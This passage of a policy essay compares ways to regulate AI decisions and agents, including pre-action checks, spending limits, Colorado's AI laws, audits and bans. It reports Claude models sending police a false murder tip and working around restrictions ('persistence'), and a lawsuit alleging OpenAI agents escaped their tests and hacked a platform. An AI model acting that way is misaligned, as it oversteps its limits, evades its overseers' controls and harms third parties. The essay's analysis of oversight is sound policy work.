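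Another option is to have software check the agent's actions first. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before dots act, as well as rules that users set themselves. In Anthropic's published tests of a similar check in Claude Code, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Such a check reduces errors if more than about 0.5% of actions are wrong, according to the formula in the section on reviewers. The threshold for the human reviewer in that section's example was 2.4%. However, the sample of 52 cases is small, and a single missed case could do serious harm, such as emptying a bank account.

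A spending limit enforced by the bank or card company doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A limit of €500 per payment would stop the €4,800 transfer, but it should come with a daily limit, since ten wrong payments of €480 would cost the same amount. A low limit also brings back the approval prompts, because a bakery often has to pay more than €500.

A delay is most useful when something has changed. The agent could hold the first payment to a new account for a day and pay known accounts at once. This would give the baker time to phone the supplier and do little harm if the invoice isn't due yet. British banks are already allowed to delay a payment by up to an extra 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

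An undo period works for actions that the user's own system controls. Deleted files can stay in a recycling bin for 30 days, and some email services hold a message for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send". The baker could notice a wrong address in that time, but only if he were watching. He can't undo an instant transfer, so a payment needs a delay before the money leaves his account.

IMDA recommends that organisations also monitor how people respond to prompts, for example by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how long they take. As with Cigna's doctors, a very short response time is a clearer sign that nobody examined the request than a low rate of rejections or changes.

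### People who were never asked

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes one case, in which a model was supposed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect.

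Anthropic instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". When instructions only list forbidden actions, any action left off the list is allowed. Mistral's distinction between reading and sending would have covered the tip, since it puts any function that sends data in the higher-risk group.

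The tip also shows why effect on others needs to be a separate criterion. It cost nothing and exposed none of the user's data, so neither a spending limit nor a rule about sensitive data would have stopped it.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports another case, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. This is a serious problem for confirmation rules, because an instruction to ask first offers no protection if the agent works around it. The company says it is changing its training. It has also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works, a measure that doesn't depend on the model's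 cooperation.

A confirmation prompt would have gone to Anthropic's staff. The staff might have stopped the tip, but they couldn't have consented for the police, the victim's family or anyone else. Asking everyone an agent might affect is impractical, so third parties need other protection.

Steele notes that some retailers and service providers ban agents from their websites, which works like an opt-out for the business. OpenAI is asking businesses to make sure they don't block agents by accident. But a police tip site has to stay open to strangers, and someone described in a false tip has no website to block the agent from.

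Disclosure could help the recipient. If the form had been labeled as an AI agent's work, the police could have set it aside or asked who was responsible. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It is less clear whether this covers a form that an official reads days later.

The recipient also needs to be told quickly when something has gone wrong. The model submitted the tip on 18 July. According to Fortune, the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay. A law could set a deadline for such warnings, as the GDPR gives companies 72 hours to report many data breaches to the authorities. But the 72 hours start only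 when the company becomes aware of the breach, so a similar rule for agents would achieve little unless operators also had to monitor what their agents send.

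## Comparison with other regulatory designs

Disclosure, consent, compensation and human final authority apply to one action at a time. Lawmakers can also regulate a whole system, for instance by requiring tests before release or yearly audits of its results, or they can ban a practice outright.

| Design | Who acts | When | Information needed | Harms it reaches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
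| The four conditions | The deployer, with the affected person or a reviewer | At each action, or after harm for compensation | The facts of one case | Individual mistakes and unwanted uses of AI | People ignore notices, and reviewers rubber-stamp |
| Approval before release | A regulator | Once per model or version | Test results | Dangerous capabilities | Tests miss how deployers later use the model |
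| Impact assessments and audits | The company or an outside auditor | Before use, then usually every year | Results across many cases | Frequent errors and group-wide bias | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Performance standards | A regulator sets a limit and the company meets it | Before and during use | The right answer in a sample of cases | High average error rates | Nobody knows or agrees on the right answer |
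| Anti-discrimination duties | The developer and deployer, then the courts | Throughout use | Outcomes by race, sex and similar traits | Worse treatment of particular groups | They miss errors that affect all groups alike |
| Outright bans | The legislature | Before anyone uses the system | Whether a company uses the banned practice | Practices that harm people even when accurate | Companies rename the practice |
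| Appeal after the fact | The affected person | After the decision | The decision and the reasons for it | Individual mistakes that someone can still repair | Few people appeal |

The designs overlap. Colorado's human review, for example, is also an appeal after the fact.

### Checks before anyone uses the system

The MONITOR Act, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, would require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced AI model. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bill was still a proposal in early December 2026.

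Regulatory approval of a model works best when the danger lies in the model itself. A regulator does not need to know who will use a model to test whether it can break into computer networks. But testing would reveal little about how a warehouse will use the model to dismiss workers, because a model can work exactly as its developer intended and still recommend dismissing a worker whose scanner is broken. The employer chooses the data, the threshold for dismissal and the manager who signs the dismissal, probably long after the regulator approves the model.

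The EU's AI Act also requires checks before a high-risk system goes on the market. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) lists the requirements, which include rules on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. For most employment and credit systems, though, the developer does the assessment itself, which is a much weaker check than a regulator's approval.

Park objects that the EU imposes all its requirements on every high-risk system, regardless of the problem each one causes. He would set different goals for different tasks, such as safety for autonomous machines, fairness and explainability for systems that allocate opportunities, and accuracy and explainability for systems that punish. International technical standards would specify how to measure these goals. One difficulty is that a decision may fit more than one category. In the warehouse example, a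 dismissal arguably both punishes a worker and allocates a job.

Park's measurements would be a kind of *performance standard*, which sets a result and lets the company decide how to reach it. A legislature might forbid lenders to use software that wrongly refuses more than 3% of creditworthy applicants. One lender could buy better data while another hired reviewers. This avoids requiring human review where it would make a system worse. But enforcing the standard requires knowing which refusals were wrong, and a lender could find out only by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, some of whom would default. Even that experiment would have been impossible in Poland's job centres, because nobody had defined the right group for an unemployed person.

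### Green's test for human oversight

Ben Green, whose experiments with Chen showed how badly people use risk scores, wants governments to test human reviewers as well as algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. He argues that such policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer whenever someone objects.

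Green proposes two steps before a government agency adopts an algorithm. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. Second, the public must be able to review the justification, and the agency must get democratic approval.

An agency could produce that evidence from old cases. Suppose it has 1,000 cases whose right answers it now knows, and the algorithm gets 100 of them wrong. The agency gives its staff the same cases with the algorithm's output. If the staff perform like the first reviewer in the earlier formula, they will get 69 wrong. If they get 110 wrong, the agency can't present them as a safeguard against error. It would have to redesign the review, justify it some other way or give up the algorithm.

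The obvious way to cheat on the test is to use ten well-rested volunteers for an afternoon and then give the real staff 300 cases a day. The test therefore has to use the real workload, and the agency should repeat it whenever the software changes. Public review also depends on honest officials. A duty to publish a justification might have stopped Robodebt, but officials who went ahead against legal advice might instead have published a misleading one.

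Green wrote about governments, and a private lender has no voters to consult. But a regulator could still demand the lender's test results, which seem to be the more valuable half of Green's proposal.

### Why Colorado changed its law

Colorado first tried regulating whole systems. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also needed a risk-management programme and had to assess a system's impact when they introduced it and every year afterwards (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026). Developers who discovered a discrimination risk had 90 days to report it to the attorney general and to deployers.

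The 2026 act, SB 26-189, removed all of this, leaving notice, explanation, correction and human review. The 2024 act already contained notices and an appeal, so the legislature mostly deleted the system-wide duties and rewrote the individual rights.

The first objections came from Governor Jared Polis, who signed the 2024 act "with reservations". DLA Piper (2024) quotes his complaint that it regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He also thought it created a complex compliance regime and feared that differing state laws would hold back innovation. His point about intent is weaker than it sounds, because American employment law has long covered some practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally. His argument about compliance was better, because a small employer would have had to write assessments before anything had gone wrong, unless it qualified for the act's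 narrow exemption.

The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, said that legislators had rushed the bill and that its definition of AI might cover all software. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that the association also objected to the appeal provision, arguing that applicants can't tell whether a decision was discriminatory and so would appeal any decision they disliked. Yet the association supported the rewritten version, which kept the appeal provision.

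Consumer advocates found the 2024 act too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised its enforcement provisions and its exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets. He traced the bill back to model legislation written by a company that sells HR software. Workday, which sells such software, said it had talked to lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado, though the Colorado bill's sponsor said Connecticut's bill had influenced his own. Workday congratulated Polis on the act, so the industry wasn't united against it. This may be partly because a big vendor can spread the cost of an assessment over thousands of customers.

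In 2025 three attempts to revise the act failed, and the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. Polis then convened a working group, whose framework dropped the bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk. Representative Jennifer Bacon, a sponsor of the new bill, argued that developers should explain their systems to the deployers who must use them properly, more than to the attorney general. According to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*, the bill passed the legislature in eight days by a combined vote of 91 to 7.

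Colorado's ACLU and Chamber of Commerce both supported the bill. "Everybody lost and everybody won," its main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told The Colorado Sun (2026). The legislative director of the Colorado AFL-CIO, speaking for a coalition of labour and consumer groups, called it a good first step. But the federation's executive director told legislators that it didn't properly protect workers and that other states shouldn't copy it. He objected most to the loss of the discrimination analyses. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the bill but wants people to be able to sue, and has promised to raise the subject again next year.

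The new act is wider in one respect. It has no exemption for small businesses, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). People can still sue for discrimination under existing state law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and that neither can use a contract to shift responsibility for its own discrimination. But a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination now has to find the statistics herself, because the law no longer requires anyone to compile them.

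### xAI's lawsuit and the hold on enforcement

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, when the state's 2024 act was still due to take effect in June. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that xAI argued that the First Amendment protects the design of AI models as expression, and that the state would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit Colorado's opinions. xAI also objected that the act's definition of discrimination excluded measures meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

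The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes this as the Trump administration's first use of litigation to limit state AI regulation. The department argued that a deployer facing liability for unequal results would, before any court had found anything unlawful, adjust its system by race or sex to equalize the results.

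This is a real risk, since the quickest way to remove a gap between two groups is to treat their scores differently. But a lender that finds that postcodes lower one group's scores without improving its predictions can instead stop using postcodes for everyone. The free-speech argument seems stronger for a chatbot's answers about politics than for an estimate of whether someone will repay a loan.

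The 2026 act drops both the duty to prevent discrimination and the exception for diversity measures, so many of xAI's claims now challenge provisions that no longer exist, according to National Law Review. The remaining duties mostly require companies to state facts about their own decisions, and American courts generally give states more freedom to require factual statements than other kinds of speech. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after its repeal.

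The case also still blocks enforcement. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a request that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had supported. The order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, covers the 2024 act and any replacement passed in the same session. It bars Weiser from even investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.

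xAI hadn't made that request by mid-November. The order gives it 28 days from the final adoption of the state's rules. If the attorney general's adoption of rules on 19 November counts as final, the deadline is 17 December 2026.

The hold permanently blocks some penalties and doesn't just delay them. Suppose the Colorado warehouse dismisses the worker on 1 March 2027 and never sends the required letter, and the court rules on 1 June. The employer broke the law on 31 March, when the letter was due. Because that is before 15 June, the order bars the attorney general from ever pursuing the employer for missing the deadline. The worker can't sue under the act either. An order against the only official who can enforce a law stops all enforcement of it. Private lawsuits would have kept some pressure on employers, because the order binds only the attorney general.

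### One decision and the whole pattern

CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports a story that James Coleman, the president of Colorado's senate, told at the signing of the 2026 act. He applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied for the same job two weeks later as James and got it. He didn't say whether software was involved. He couldn't have known from the first application alone whether he had faced discrimination, and hardly any rejected applicants have a second one to compare.

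A reviewer has the same problem. Suppose lending software approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, and the two groups are equally likely to repay. In a sample of 100 files from each group, the expected gap is 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a loan officer who has seen that many files couldn't tell bias from chance. An auditor with 1,000 files from each group could, because the standard deviation falls to about 2.2 points. Each refusal may also come with a plausible reason, such as a short credit history, so honest letters and careful reviews could leave the gap unchanged.

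The audit would also miss the warehouse worker's problem. One broken scanner among 500 barely changes the average error rate, and it doesn't discriminate against any group. An auditor might correctly report that the software is right about 98% of workers, but that doesn't help someone in the other 2%. The warehouse worker knows something about her own case that isn't in any dataset, and a rule about individual decisions gives her a chance to say it before or after the dismissal.

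A worker's complaint is also useful to the auditor. If 40 workers successfully contest their scan counts in one year and 35 of them used the same model of scanner, the employer has found a fault that didn't show up in its yearly statistics. Colorado's deployers must keep compliance records for three years, so the state could collect the results of contested decisions without bringing back the full impact assessments.

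### The price of a corrected error

Crenshaw complained in October that Colorado had published no estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. Opponents could have asked for a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of the proposed rules' publication in the state register, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

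The hypothetical lender can show what such an analysis would compare. Its software decides 10,000 applications a year, wrongly refuses 400 people and rightly refuses 2,600. All the numbers are invented, and none of the methods creates new errors:

- **Review of every case.** A loan officer spends €15 of working time on each application and corrects 100 wrongful refusals. The total is €150,000, or €1,500 per corrected error.
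- **Review on request.** Notices cost €5,000. Of the people refused, 120 with a good case and 260 with a bad one ask for a review. Each review costs €40, because the officer talks to the applicant, and the lender corrects 60 refusals. The total is €20,200, or about €337 per corrected error.
- **A yearly audit.** The audit and the resulting repairs to the software cost €60,000 and cut wrongful refusals from 400 to 300. That is €600 per error.

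In the earlier example, a wrongful refusal cost the applicant €1,000 on average. Of the three methods, only reviewing every case costs more than the harm it prevents. Review on request costs the least per error but leaves 340 people wrongly refused.

Whether an audit is cheaper than review depends on the lender's size. Review costs about the same per corrected error at any volume, while the total cost of an audit is much the same for a small lender as for a large one. If the audit always removes a quarter of the wrongful refusals, it costs €60 per error for a lender with 100,000 applications and €6,000 for one with 1,000. It becomes cheaper than review on request at about 18,000 applications. This supports the complaint that yearly assessments are a poor fit for small firms, but also supports keeping them for large ones, which Colorado didn't do.

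A lender could also combine the two cheaper methods. After the audit, 300 wrongful refusals remain. If the same share of people ask for a review, the lender corrects 45 of these refusals for €19,000. Together, the audit and the reviews deal with 145 errors for €79,000. Reviewing every case would correct fewer errors and cost roughly twice as much.

These results depend on two assumptions that often fail in practice. If only 20 of the wrongly refused applicants and 130 others ask for a review, each corrected error costs €1,100. If the lender repairs nothing after the audit, as New York City's hiring law allows employers to do, it has spent money without preventing any errors.

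### Banning the practice

California's AB 1883 bans the inference of emotions at work. The EU's AI Act has a similar ban for workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical and safety purposes.

A ban makes sense for software that rates workers' emotions because none of the four conditions would help much. Suppose a camera in the warehouse watches a worker's face and the software rates her hostility at 80 out of 100. She could read the score in a notice but couldn't prove what she had been feeling. Her consent would be doubtful for the same reasons as most consent at work. A manager can check a scan count against the scanner's repair record, but has no record of her mood to check the rating against. She could claim damages only if she could prove the rating caused her a loss.

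Once an inspector has found the software, a ban is easier to enforce than a rule requiring human review. The inspector needs to show only that the employer used the software, whereas a review rule requires evidence of how carefully the manager considered the decision. Finding the software is harder under a ban, because an employer that breaks the ban won't announce it.

Definitions are the other weak point of a ban. If a law bans software that reads moods from faces, a vendor might sell the same product as a measure of "engagement" or "tiredness". An exception for safety is reasonable, because a forklift driver who is falling asleep is a real danger, but a vendor could use it to relabel a banned product. Few other practices are as easy to condemn as reading moods from faces. If a legislature banned all software from dismissals, employers would lose accurate records along with faulty ones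 and would rely on managers' guesses instead.

### The man with the red flag

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 was an early law requiring people to accompany a machine. It required at least three people with each vehicle, one of them walking ahead with a red flag, and limited speeds to 4 miles per hour, or 2 in towns. The flag bearer warned riders, helped horses get past and signalled to the driver to stop when necessary. He thus disclosed the machine's approach to third parties and had a limited power to stop it.

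The comparison between a human-review rule and Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is partly fair. It implies that the rule is a nervous reaction to a new technology and will look absurd in 30 years. Parliament wrote the act for heavy steam engines, two decades before the first petrol cars, and its restrictions applied to much lighter vehicles until a new act exempted them in 1896. A review duty written for unreliable software could similarly outlast its purpose and require human review even where it makes a system less accurate. A legislature could guard against this with an expiry date, or by requiring fresh evidence every few years that the reviewers still help.

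But much of the harm came from the speed limit. A 20-mile journey took at least five hours, however many people walked alongside, so the act removed the main advantage of an engine. By contrast, requiring a manager to spend an hour on each dismissal doesn't slow down the software that counts parcels or plans deliveries. It adds work only to the decisions that the law selects.

The flag bearer also had an easier job than most reviewers. He could see a frightened horse, and he knew what to do about it. The warehouse manager sees a low number on a screen, with no sign that the scanner that produced it is broken. The history of the flag is therefore weak evidence about whether human review works.

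Park's account of what followed the act is more useful. The law came to manage cars through liability for accidents, insurance and safety regulation, which correspond to a compensation duty and to performance standards. But for more than a century after the flag requirement ended, the law still expected every car to have a human driver, and later one who had passed a test.

### Harm without a decision to review

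All four conditions assume that somebody can identify an action and the person it affects. In November 2026, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over events that don't fit this assumption. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents got out of their test environments at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later.

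A rule requiring approval for each consequential action would have achieved nothing if the agents never asked. Nobody at OpenAI had planned the attack, so nobody could have notified the platform's owners or sought their consent beforehand. The company could compensate the owners of a hacked platform, but not the victims of a catastrophe whose damages exceeded what it could pay.

Approval before release might also come too late. The agents were inside OpenAI when they allegedly escaped, and a regulator whose powers begin at release has no authority over a developer's own tests. To address this kind of harm, an approval law would also have to cover a model's internal use.

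Illinois regulates the developer instead. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's new law, signed in July, as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company isolates its tests from the internet and whether it would notice within hours if an agent got out. Neither safeguard requires a human to approve each step. But a company may train and test several models between audits. The warehouse worker also wouldn't learn anything about her scanner from an audit of the developer.
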